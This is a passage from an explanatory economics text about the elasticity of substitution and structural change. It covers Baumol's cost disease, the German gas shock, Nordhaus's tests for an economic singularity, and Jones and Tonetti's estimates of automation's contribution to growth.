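British textiles are the opposite case. Their share of the economy grew as machines made cloth cheaper, which seems to require a σ above one. But much of that cloth was exported. Cotton goods made up nearly half of British exports around 1830, and many foreign customers bought them in place of cloth handwoven closer to home. This is substitution between two producers of cloth, which can be very strong even if σ between cloth and everything else is low. The textile case is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if every country automated the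 same work at once, because an industry cannot grow worldwide by taking customers from foreign competitors.

### The cost disease

In 1967 William Baumol divided the economy into a progressive sector, which adopts new technology, and a stagnant one, which uses only labour. Because the two compete for the same workers, the stagnant sector has to match the wage increases that productivity growth brings in the progressive sector. Its own output per worker doesn't grow, so its costs and prices keep rising. Baumol still expected labour to move into the stagnant sector.

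Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, derive the condition for this. Their sectors share one production function and differ only in how fast productivity grows, so a product's relative price rises by exactly as much as its productivity lags behind. For any two sectors i and j that make consumer products, the share rule then gives

growth of relative employment (i to j) = (1−σ) × (productivity growth in j − productivity growth in i)

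Labour moves towards the slower sector if σ is below one and away from it if σ is above one. Take two sectors that start with equal employment, with productivity growth of 3% a year in one and 1% in the other:

| σ between the two products | Slow sector's share of employment after 50 years | After 100 years | Overall productivity growth after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% | 1.2% |
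| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 2.8% |

The slow sector's relative price rises by 2% a year in every row. Ngai and Pissarides cite international evidence that sectors' shares of real consumption change much less than their shares of spending. In their model, this requires σ to be below 0.5, because relative quantities change in proportion to σ and relative spending in proportion to 1−σ. The model leaves out income effects, which may explain some of the pattern.

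Baumol also claimed that growth would slow towards zero. Ngai and Pissarides find instead that the whole economy can grow at a constant rate while labour moves between sectors. Their model includes capital, which Baumol left out, and they measure output in units of manufactured goods. In *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022) point out that the slowdown reappears on such a growth path if one measures GDP as statistical offices do.

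They also estimate how much the cost disease has slowed productivity growth in the United States. They hold 63 industries at their average shares of output in 1948–52 and recalculate total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of capital and labour. It would have grown by 0.81% a year between 1949 and 2019 instead of 0.57%, and would have ended 18% higher. The cost disease slowed growth most in the 1980s, by 0.48 percentage points a year, and the effect had fallen to 0.13 points by the 2010s.

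Income effects complicate the prediction that the sector with the slowest productivity growth comes to dominate the economy. In the model of Comin and colleagues, households also shift their spending towards luxuries as they get richer, and a luxury with moderate productivity growth can crowd out a necessity with slower growth. So even with σ below one, the sector that ends up limiting growth may not be the one with the slowest productivity growth.

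### Final spending and value added

Economists measure sectors by either final spending or value added. When they use final spending, they classify what households buy, so the whole price of a cotton shirt counts as manufacturing. When they use value added, they classify the work behind the shirt, so the raw cotton counts as agriculture, the weaving and sewing as manufacturing, and the shop's margin as services.

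Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013), in *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, apply both measures to the United States from 1947 to 2010. They use a demand formula with a subsistence requirement for food and an allowance that makes services a luxury. With final spending they estimate a σ of 0.85, and a version that fixes σ at one fits almost as well. With value added they estimate 0.002, so households consume the three kinds of work in nearly fixed proportions. (With the extra terms in the formula, σ is not exactly the elasticity between any two categories, but the contrast is far too large for that to explain it.)

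The explanation for the growth of services also depends on which measure is used. Herrendorf and colleagues hold relative prices at their 1947 level and let income rise as it did. With final spending, this reproduces most of the change in shares, while price changes alone would have moved the shares in the wrong direction. With value added, the same exercise fits much worse, and changes in relative prices become important.

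Restaurants show how one economy can produce both results. Final spending data count supermarket food as agriculture and restaurant meals as services, so they show substitution between the two sectors when people eat out less and cook more. Value-added data count the ingredients of both as agriculture, so much of that substitution disappears. Part of the income effect also disappears, because farmers supply the ingredients for both cheap and expensive meals.

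Substitution within broad categories can be easy even if there is none between them, so a σ near zero is compatible with people readily choosing between the cinema and a football match. Herrendorf and colleagues point out that both outings combine a building with performers' time, so people can switch between them without changing the mix of goods and services.

They warn against combining a σ estimated from final spending with production functions for value added. Models of automation usually describe how capital and labour produce each sector's output, so the appropriate σ is the value-added estimate, which is lower. The size of the difference is less certain, because Comin and colleagues report similar results with either measure. This suggests that the gap between 0.85 for final spending and zero for value added depends partly on the demand formula.

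The treatment of investment is another source of error. Many studies attribute all investment to manufacturing and subtract it from that sector's output to calculate household consumption of manufactured goods. But American investment has exceeded manufacturing value added since 1999, so the subtraction would give a negative number. By 2010, services supplied about half of the value added in investment.

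### Substitution among services

Services make up about four-fifths of American output, so substitution between goods and services matters less than it once did. Duernecker and colleagues divide services into a progressive group, where labour productivity has grown by 2.35% a year since 1947, and a stagnant group, where it has grown by 0.33%. The progressive group includes telecommunications, wholesale trade and airlines, and the stagnant group includes hospitals, schools and restaurants. Using value added, they estimate a σ of 0.27 between goods and services as a whole, but 1.03 between the two groups of services.

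The evidence for the second number comes from a change around 1970. Until then, stagnant services became more expensive relative to progressive ones, and their share of spending on services grew. Afterwards their relative price rose faster, but their share levelled off. If the two groups were complements, faster price increases should have pushed the share up more quickly. The model fits the data if stagnant services are luxuries, so rising income increases their share, and σ is above one, so increases in their relative price reduce it. After 1970 the two effects roughly cancelled out.

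If σ between stagnant and progressive services is above one, Baumol's worst case cannot happen. When productivity in stagnant services grows slowly enough, their prices rise so fast that households switch from them to progressive services, even if stagnant services are luxuries. Duernecker and colleagues project that overall labour productivity growth will slow only from 0.81% a year in 2019–39 to 0.74% in 2069–89 if each sector's productivity keeps growing at its 1999–2019 rate. With no productivity growth in stagnant services, it would slow from 0.73% to 0.65%.

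A value of 1.03 is weak evidence for ruling anything out, because a version of the model with σ fixed at one matches the national data almost as well. Duernecker and colleagues prefer the higher value because household survey data also suggest a value above one. Their projection for this century is more reliable than their result for the very long run, because it depends largely on arithmetic. Goods fell from 45% of output in 1947 to 20% in 2019, which leaves their share much less room to fall. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) also expect the drag to diminish rapidly in the United States, but not in Europe, where some stagnant services have expanded greatly.

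Errors in measuring quality also affect these figures. Measured productivity in American restaurants falls by 0.5% a year. If expensive restaurants with more staff per table have replaced cheap ones, and statisticians count the extra staff but miss the better meals, true productivity may not have fallen. The relative price of stagnant services would then have risen by less than measured, and the projected slowdown would be smaller.

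### Inputs bought from other firms

Firms have fewer alternatives than households do. A family can spend less on restaurants and more on phone calls, but a carmaker can't replace steel with legal advice. *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?* (Atalay 2017) estimates σ between the inputs that American industries buy from one another, using annual input-output tables for 1997–2013, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Atalay regresses the change in an input's share of an industry's purchases on the change in the input's relative price, and the slope is 1−σ.

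In the data, an input's share of spending rises when the input becomes more expensive, whereas the share would stay constant if the elasticity of substitution, σ, were one. Atalay's estimates of σ are consistently below 0.2. At 0.2, a 10% rise in the relative price of steel raises a carmaker's spending on steel, relative to its other purchases, by about 8%.

Such a low value changes how economists explain recessions. When a strike stops the production of car parts, assembly plants cut output and order less steel, so output falls in all three industries together. An economist who assumes that σ is one expects these industries to avoid most of the disruption, and so attributes the joint fall to a shock that hit all industries. Atalay finds that shocks to individual industries explain 83% of the variation in American output growth with the estimated elasticities, but only 21% if every elasticity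 is set to one.

The Japanese earthquake of March 2011 provides a cleaner test, because American demand did not cause the loss of supplies. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, studied the American affiliates of Japanese multinationals, which import many of their parts from Japan. They had no monthly firm-level output data, so they used exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy. In the months after the earthquake, output fell roughly one for one with imports from Japan, although the affiliates also used many inputs from elsewhere. The estimated σ is 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and 0.03 between materials and the firm's own capital and labour.

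For other American firms that imported from Japan, σ between Japanese and other materials was about 0.4 to 0.6. The affiliates' σ was lower, at 0.2, probably because they relied on parts made to their parents' designs, which no other supplier had in stock. The 0.2 estimate applies to a sudden loss of specialised parts over a few months, and firms with more time could have found or built another source.

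### Energy and time

How easily other inputs can replace energy depends heavily on how much time people have to adjust. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson treat American output since 1949 as a combination of fossil energy and a bundle of capital and labour. Energy's share of income closely follows its price from year to year, and they estimate a σ of about 0.02 between energy and the bundle. Cars, boilers and factories need a certain amount of fuel, and their owners can do little to reduce it until they replace the equipment.

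Over decades the economy adapts much more. Hassler and colleagues' estimate implies that energy-saving technology improved slowly before the oil price rise of 1973 and much faster afterwards, while improvement in technology that saves capital and labour slowed. They attribute this to researchers working to save whatever has become expensive. In their model, the long-run share of income paid for energy is therefore fairly stable, as it would be if σ were one.

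This split between substitution and technology depends on the same kind of assumption as the capital–labour estimates. With σ at 0.02, almost any lasting fall in energy use per unit of output counts as new technology, including some falls that other economists would call substitution. Someone forecasting output ten or twenty years ahead needs to include the response whether it is called substitution or technology.

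Germany's dependence on Russian energy provided a test of substitution over a period of months. In 2021 Germany got about 55% of its imported gas from Russia. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Bachmann and colleagues estimated in *What if?* that an immediate stop to Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by between 0.5% and 3%. In April, Germany's leading economic institutes jointly forecast a larger loss, equal to about 6.5% of annual GDP over two years, with GDP shrinking by 2.2% in 2023. Some industry leaders predicted an economic collapse.

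Much of the disagreement was about σ between gas and everything else. For a small loss of gas, σ hardly matters, since the fall in output is close to gas's share of the economy times the percentage lost. For a large loss it matters enormously. If gas accounts for 1% of output, roughly its share in Germany before the crisis, the CES function gives:

| σ between gas and other inputs | Fall in output if gas use falls by 20% | If gas use falls by 30% |
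|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.04 | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Nearly all of the difference in the predicted result comes from elasticities between zero and 0.1. Rounding 0.1 down to zero changes the prediction from a mild recession to a catastrophe, whereas choosing between 0.5 and one barely affects it.

Russia reduced its gas deliveries from June 2022 and shut the main pipeline around the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, report that German gas consumption fell by about 20% overall, by 26% in industry and by 17% among households. Chemical firms, for example, imported ammonia instead of making it from gas. Production in energy-intensive industries dropped sharply, but total industrial production held up much better. German GDP grew in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023.

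That outcome is hard to reconcile with a σ of 0.04 or less, but it fits any value of 0.1 or higher. It doesn't narrow the range further, because a mild winter reduced heating, the government subsidised energy bills, and nobody knows exactly how the economy would have grown with Russian gas. Other suppliers also replaced much of the missing gas. German firms had about six months to prepare between the invasion and the end of deliveries, while the American affiliates of Japanese firms had no warning.

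## Tests for an approaching economic singularity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, uses "singularity" for a point after which advances in information technology make economic growth rise rapidly and keep rising. He dates it to the year in which growth passes 20%. He argues that an economy on this path should show signs of it in its national statistics, and that σ between information and other inputs determines whether it is on the path. Nordhaus circulated a first set of tests in September 2015, changed some of them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), and published the final article, Nordhaus (2021), under the same title. Figures below without another source come from the 2017 revision.

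### Growth through demand and through production

Growth could speed up if households shift their spending towards whatever is getting cheaper. Suppose people buy only information and handicrafts, and productivity grows by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending. If σ between the two products is above one, information takes a rising share of spending and total growth climbs towards 10%. Nordhaus calls this "growth euphoria", the reverse of Baumol's cost disease. Growth euphoria can't cause a singularity, because total growth never exceeds growth in the fastest sector.

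The effect can also be very slow. Computers made up about 2.0% of American consumer spending in 2000, and their relative price was falling by about 10% a year. If σ between computers and other goods is 1.25, then by the share rule spending on computers relative to everything else rises by 0.25 × 10%, or 2.5% a year. After ten years their share is about 2.6%, which Nordhaus finds close to what happened. The larger share raises annual consumption growth only from 1.20% to 1.26%. At this pace computers would take about 155 years to reach half of all spending.

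Production has no such ceiling, because machines help to produce more machines. Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and information capital, and treats every input other than information capital as labour. Output growth is

α × (h + growth of capital) + (1−α) × growth of labour

where α is capital's share of income and h is the rate at which capital improves. If σ between capital and labour is below one, α falls towards zero and output grows only as fast as the workforce. If σ is exactly one, α is constant and growth is steady. If σ is above one, α approaches one and output becomes proportional to effective capital, the quantity of machines multiplied by their productivity. Output per machine then rises by h every year. An economy that invests a constant fraction of its output therefore adds machines at an ever faster rate, and growth has no upper limit.

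In his simulation, the workforce is constant, capital improves by 10% a year, and σ between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth explodes after about 70 years. Wages are growing by 200% a year in year 80, although nearly all income goes to capital by then. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that the rate of innovation never changes in this simulation. All the acceleration comes from substitution and investment.

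The timing depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. For capital's share to rise from 40% to 80%, capital income has to grow sixfold relative to labour income. This takes a 7,800-fold increase in effective capital per worker if σ is 1.25, but only a 36-fold increase if σ is 2.

Nordhaus assumes that capital improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. The growth rate in his model rises forever, but output is finite in every year. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the improvement comes from data that the economy accumulates as it produces, and output can become infinite by a certain date even if each additional batch of data is much less useful than the last.

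### The consumption test

Nordhaus tests the demand route with official American data on up to 90 categories of consumer spending, starting in 1929. He regresses the change in each category's share of spending on the change in its relative price. A positive coefficient means categories lose share as they become cheaper, so σ is below one. Under the share rule, the coefficient equals 1−σ, which gives the last column below.

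| Period | Coefficient | t-statistic | Implied σ between consumption categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 2.59 | 0.10 |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | −1.58 | 1.17 |
| All periods pooled | 0.19 | 2.10 | 0.81 |

The pooled result points towards stagnation, so the singularity hypothesis fails this test. But that result comes mostly from the two decades after the Second World War. The estimate for the most recent period has the opposite sign and isn't statistically significant, so the safest reading is that spending shares have had little to do with prices since 1969. Nordhaus estimates that shifts in spending have slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

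Six categories of information technology show no consistent pattern either. All six became cheaper between 1990 and 2012, but three gained share and three lost it. The share of internet services grew fastest, at 24.7% a year, while their relative price fell by 5.4% a year. Hardly anyone had an internet connection in 1990, so most of that increase reflects the arrival of a new product rather than substitution.

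### Six tests of production

The original production tests cover productivity, capital's share of income, the price of capital, the amount of capital relative to output, information capital's share of all capital, and wages. A forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists them with their results.

If a singularity is approaching, productivity growth should rise from decade to decade. US growth in total factor productivity peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014, so the US data fail this test. Nordhaus considers rising productivity growth the central prediction but weak evidence of a singularity, because many other things can cause it.

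As a singularity approaches, capital's share of income should approach 100%. Nordhaus counts all income other than pay as capital income and finds that capital's share has risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, so this test passes. In his simulation, growth reaches 20% a year at about the time capital's share crosses 80%. If the share kept rising by 0.47 points a year from roughly 40% in 2015, it would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years.

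This comparison is mismatched because the model includes only information capital, whereas the 40% includes the return on shops, trucks and pipelines. If all the capital earning that 40% improved by 10% a year, that alone would already be raising output by at least 4% a year.

Capital should also become rapidly cheaper relative to labour. Computers did, but the 2015 paper found that other capital was getting cheaper only slowly. Computers made up just 0.5% of the value of private capital in 2012, too little to change the average, so the test fails.

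The next two tests, on the amount of capital and on wages, use the data in this table:

| Average annual growth | 1960–1990 | 1990–2000 | 2000–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private capital, relative to output | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| Information-processing equipment, relative to output | 6.4% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Software, relative to output | 18.2% | 10.2% | 3.2% |
| Real wages in private business | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.5% (to 2013) |

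If a singularity is approaching, capital should grow ever faster relative to output, but total capital has been shrinking relative to output. The quantity of information capital has grown faster than output, though by a smaller margin in each period. The prediction is doubtful, because in the late stage of Nordhaus's own model output is proportional to effective capital, so the ratio of capital to output stops rising.

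If a singularity were approaching, wage growth should accelerate, but it slowed after 2000. Average wages could still hide the effect. Nordhaus considers a version in which machines are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers, whose wages then fall in step with the price of machines while skilled wages rise sharply. He compares these workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who earned a premium for adding columns of numbers quickly until mechanical calculators made the skill worthless.

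The remaining test is whether information-processing equipment and intellectual property make up a rising share of private capital. This test is met, as their combined share rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012. But at the average growth rate since 1960, the share would take almost 140 years from 2012 to reach 80%. Most of the increase came before 1990, and the share of information-processing equipment alone fell after 1990.

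The singularity hypothesis failed five of the 2015 paper's seven tests, including the one on consumption, and the two it passed imply a singularity about a century away.

### Changes in 2017 and 2021

The 2017 revision drops the tests on capital prices and wages. One of the replacement tests is whether σ between capital and labour is above one. Nordhaus estimates it from American business data for 1948–2014 and gets 1.08 if he assumes that technical change is neutral, but 0.66 if he allows a steady trend in the relative productivity of capital and labour. This dependence on the assumed form of technical change is the identification problem that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez described in 1978, and Nordhaus rates the test ambiguous.

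He also calculates an elasticity between information capital and other capital by comparing changes in their shares of the capital stock with changes in their relative prices. This gives 1.57 for information-processing equipment and 3.46 for intellectual property over 1929–2015, but only 0.71 and 1.28 over 2000–2015. The calculation attributes every change in share to price, including changes caused by firms finding new uses for computers or doing more research, so the long-run values are probably too high.

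The other new test is whether official statistics are missing a productivity boom. If statisticians underestimated improvements in the computers that airlines buy, airlines would seem to produce more flights from the same inputs, and their measured productivity would jump. Nordhaus finds no general jump in industries that use information technology. This check doesn't work for computers and phones sold to consumers, so he calculates an upper limit for the error. These purchases are about 2.5% of GDP, and he assumes that statisticians underestimate their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year. The revision mistakenly gives the effect on total productivity growth as 0.025 points, but 2.5% of 10 points is 0.25. An error of 0.25 points would matter for an economy whose productivity grows by 1% a year, but it would not be large enough to hide a singularity.

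With these changes, four of the six production tests are negative or ambiguous and two are weakly positive. The 2021 article keeps the same six indicators, according to *Tracking the economic singularity*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that continues Nordhaus's project. The article's introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), describes its finding that the singularity is not near as a "tentative conclusion" and presents the tests as early warnings. The final version therefore still gives a negative answer, but it puts more emphasis on repeating the tests.

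### Readings for 2025 and 2026

Productivity growth has picked up, though by how much is disputed. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued in February 2026 that a "liftoff" had begun, according to *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma 2026). He estimated growth of 2.7% in 2025, against a ten-year average of 1.4%, according to a summary of that article by AllMind AI, a financial news service. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports an estimate of 1.9% for the same year, slightly below the long-run average.

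Brynjolfsson's case relies partly on a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Fewer workers for the same output means higher productivity. But the 403,000 jobs removed are only a quarter of one percent of American payroll employment, so the revision can explain at most about a third of the gap between the two estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of 2.4% productivity growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026 is above the long-run average of about 2%, but American productivity has grown this fast many times before without accelerating further.

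Brynjolfsson explains the timing with the "J-curve". Firms that adopt a new technology first spend years reorganising, which costs money and adds little to measured output, and they benefit later. This makes the productivity test harder to interpret, since weak growth may mean that AI has little effect or that firms are still preparing to use it. Ma cites Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who observes that output in information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell, and attributes this largely to AI.

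Capital's share of income has continued to rise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share in American business outside farming at 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, which leaves 47.3% for everything else. If we add Nordhaus's 0.47 points a year to that figure, capital's share reaches 80% in 2096, almost the same date as before. Some of the latest rise comes from customs duties rather than machines. The data company Haver Analytics points out that the official measure counts these duties as part of output, although neither workers nor owners of capital receive them. If workers earn 53 out of an output of 100 and new duties add 1 to its price, labour's measured share falls to 52.5%. Haver Analytics removed such taxes and found that the widely predicted further decline in labour's share from AI had not happened by the first quarter of 2026.

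Investment has changed most. The Nightly cites an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that spending on data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Much of this equipment comes from abroad, and imports don't count towards GDP, so the net contribution was smaller. Such a boom raises information capital's share of the capital stock before anyone knows whether the equipment will pay for itself.

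The Stanford lab tracks 12 indicators, including three from Nordhaus's list. It leaves out σ between capital and labour, because up-to-date estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, and the capital–output ratio, because a singularity could move it either way. On 1 July 2026 the ratings were:

| Evidence for a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
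| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software relative to research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. An undated earlier version of its page gives the same ratings except for interest rates, which it rated neutral.

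To rate each indicator, the lab fits a trend to its data up to 2019 but compares recent data with the trend's level in 2010. An indicator counts as mild evidence if it exceeds 80% of the values that random variation around that level would produce, and as strong evidence if it exceeds 95%. A series that has risen steadily since 2010 can therefore get a strong rating without speeding up. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. If nothing had changed since 2010, about two or three of the 12 indicators would be rated mild or strong by chance. Six are, which suggests that something has changed, but several of them measure the same boom in computing investment.

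### Computers' share of income

Information capital's share of income matches Nordhaus's model more closely than the share of all capital does. Jones and Tonetti calculate that the share for computers in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Its later fall to 3.0% suggests that σ between computers and other inputs is below one.

The computer data support a σ below one, but they support a σ as low as 0.3 only if new uses for computers offset most of the predicted fall in their share. Suppose the price of computing has fallen by 10% a year relative to other inputs for 25 years. With a σ of 0.3 between computers and other inputs, the share rule predicts a fall from 4.3% to 0.7%. The share actually fell to 3.0%, which implies a σ of about 0.86. But firms also found many new tasks for computers over those years, which would have kept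 the share up even with a much lower σ.

By contrast, the income share of software-related assets is increasing, according to Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. They attribute about half of recent growth in American labour productivity to the production and use of software. AI needs both computers and software, so an analyst who looks only at computers could mistake a shift of income from computers to software for a decline in the importance of information capital.

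### Indicators for AI capital

Bontadini and colleagues propose two indicators specifically for AI capital, which they define as a combination of software, data and computing power. The indicators are its share of income and how fast its rental price falls, and neither is enough on its own. If the rental price falls and the income share rises, AI capital and labour are substitutes or firms are finding new uses for AI. If both fall, AI may be spreading quickly as a complement to labour, or firms may not yet have reorganised to use it.

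The rental price is what one year's use of an asset costs:

rental price = purchase price × (required return + depreciation + rate of price decline)

The April 2026 draft puts a minus sign before the last term, but the derivation in its footnote gives a plus. For example, if a server costs $100,000, the required return is 5%, depreciation is 20% and server prices fall by 30% a year, a year's use costs $55,000. A year later, a new server costs $70,000 and a year's use costs $38,500. The rental price has also fallen by 30%, so economists can track the cost of AI capital through cloud prices even when firms never buy a server.

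Cloud services make the income share harder to measure. When a firm buys its own AI system, national accounts record an investment and count the return as the firm's capital income. When the firm pays by use for access to a model, the accounts record the payment as an intermediate input, as they do for electricity. Suppose a firm pays $60 million in wages, earns $5 million on AI systems it owns and spends $5 million on cloud AI services. Its AI capital appears to earn 8% as much as its workers, but the true figure, counting the cloud services, is about 17%. The missing income appears as profit at the cloud provider.

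The two errors roughly cancel out for the whole economy, unless the providers charge well above cost. They don't cancel out for individual industries, so estimates of σ between AI capital and labour in the industries that use AI will be too low. International accounting rules revised in 2025 cover some long-term contracts for dedicated equipment, but not pay-per-use access, which is how most firms buy AI.

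Bontadini and colleagues' trial price index suggests that AI will spread widely in the coming years. Their estimates of substitution are less encouraging, which they consider consistent with weak links and with too little investment in reorganising firms. Spending is also far ahead of use. They put worldwide sales of AI chips at about $180 billion in 2025, compared with $72 billion for AI software and services, so the data are currently more informative about a few companies that build AI than about the many that might use it.

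### Could the tests give warning?

Any of Nordhaus's original indicators can move for reasons unrelated to a singularity, and each could miss a real one.

| Indicator | What else could move it | How it could miss a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Recovery from a recession; changes in which industries grow | Firms may spend years reorganising first |
| Capital's income share | Higher markups; import duties; automation when tasks are complements | Cheaper machines can offset the effect of automation |
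| Price of capital | Cheaper imports; lower interest rates | A rush to build data centres can make chips dearer |
| Capital relative to output | A recession that reduces output | Each machine produces more as growth accelerates |
| Information capital's share of all capital | An investment bubble; falling property values | Prices can fall as fast as quantities rise |
| Wages | A shortage of workers | Gains may go to a small group |

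All three tests would have been positive in 2000, when productivity and wages were growing faster than they had for years and computers' share of income was at a peak. That would have been a false alarm, because within a few years wage growth had slowed and the income share was falling. A boom in AI investment could raise several indicators together in the same way.

The tests are better suited to a gradual change, because the mechanism Nordhaus had in mind moves income shares over decades. Even then, a straight-line projection gives a date that is too late. For example, under his assumptions, capital might start with 40% of income in an economy that invests 20% of output, loses 5% of its capital a year and produces 0.4 units of output per unit of capital. Capital's share then rises by about 0.6 percentage points in the first year. At that pace, it would reach 80% after about 65 years, but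 in the model it takes a little under 50, because faster growth leads to more investment in machines. A commenter in the forum discussion objected more broadly that Nordhaus relies on a small amount of fairly short-term data and an "opinionated" model of technological change.

In that model, growth accelerates only if σ between capital and labour is above one. In the task models, growth can also explode when σ between tasks is far below one, if machines take over the last bottleneck tasks. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation of production would sharply raise growth and lower labour's share of income. Until shortly before that point, people would still do essential, well-paid work. Capital's share could hold steady, estimates of σ from past data would stay below one, and growth could look ordinary. Nordhaus's tests would show the change only once it was under way, and official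 statistics are published months late and later revised.

Two of the Stanford lab's additions, interest rates and supply-chain measures, might react sooner. Interest rates could rise before growth does if investors see the change coming, though they also rise when governments borrow more. The supply-chain measures track the share of spending on a product that ultimately goes to capital, counting the firm that sells it and every supplier up the chain. At 100%, machines would be making that product without human labour at any stage. This could happen in one industry, such as electronics, while the national figures still looked normal. In July 2026 the measure for electronics was flat or slightly falling, and the highest value in any industry was below its peak from earlier in the century.

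## Growth forecasts that assume a low elasticity

Economists who use task models to forecast the effects of AI have to assume a value for σ between tasks, because nobody has measured it directly. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 because estimates of σ between capital and labour set an upper limit and because computers' share of income has fallen. In their March 2026 draft, they use this value to explain past productivity growth in the United States and then to project future growth, though they warn that the numbers may change.

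### Better machines or better workers

In their model, productivity grows because machines get better at the tasks they do, because people get better at theirs, or for other reasons such as higher product quality. Let m, p and z be the annual rates of these three kinds of progress, and s capital's share of income. Total factor productivity then grows by

(p + z) + s × (m − p)

All tasks improve at the rate p + z, and the tasks that machines do gain an extra m − p. Moving a task from a person to a machine adds nothing by itself, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The benefit comes afterwards, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti compare this to the contribution of new firms to growth, which is very small if one counts only each firm's first year but accounts for nearly all growth if one counts every firm founded since 1900.

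In American private business from 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%. The national accounts don't record m, p or z, so Jones and Tonetti work them out from labour-augmenting productivity, which grew by 2.3% a year. Automation contributed to that growth by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this concentration adds x/(1−σ) to it. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, it adds 2.4 points, which leaves about −0.1% for p + z. Machines therefore account for all of the 1.2% growth in total factor productivity, which means they must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than workers.

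The lower bound of 3.6 points on the machines' lead depends on the assumption that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average remaining human task. If they use less, the lead could be smaller. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines. People are slow at such tasks, so the tasks absorb a lot of labour until machines take over.

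Workers hardly improved in 73 years, not counting the effect of more schooling, which the official figures already remove. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate without a computer is much better at writing essays or inverting matrices today than a graduate was in 1950.

### Asking ChatGPT when tasks were automated

Statistical offices publish every number in this calculation except the automation rate x. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research instead. They asked it to list tasks that had been essential since 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did at ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers with equal weights. For private business, the automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

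Small errors in these shares have a large effect on the automation rate, which would be half as large if the true figure for 2023 were 64% instead of 81%. The published instructions also look unfinished. The prompt for the car industry refers to "the fraction of farms" that have automated each task, apparently a leftover from the prompt for agriculture. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure its uncertainty.

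### Freezing automation in 1950

To measure how much automation contributed, Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task. The output of the automated tasks would have become increasingly abundant, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%. With that share near zero, faster machines would have added almost nothing to growth, and the economy would have lost at least 1.0 percentage point of productivity growth a year, or 87% of the total. The exercise assumes that machines and workers would have improved at the same rates without further automation, although researchers would presumably have worked on different things.

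The loss is smaller in individual industries, partly because the imagined freeze starts only in 1987 for most of them. It is 57% in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and 20% in computers.

*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. That share may depend on how growth is defined. Output per unit of labour grew by slightly more than 2% a year, so a loss of one percentage point is about half of that growth but most of the growth in total factor productivity.

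The results for private business change considerably with σ and with the automation rate:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth from workers and other sources (p + z), at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' annual lead over workers (m − p), at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Productivity growth lost by freezing automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

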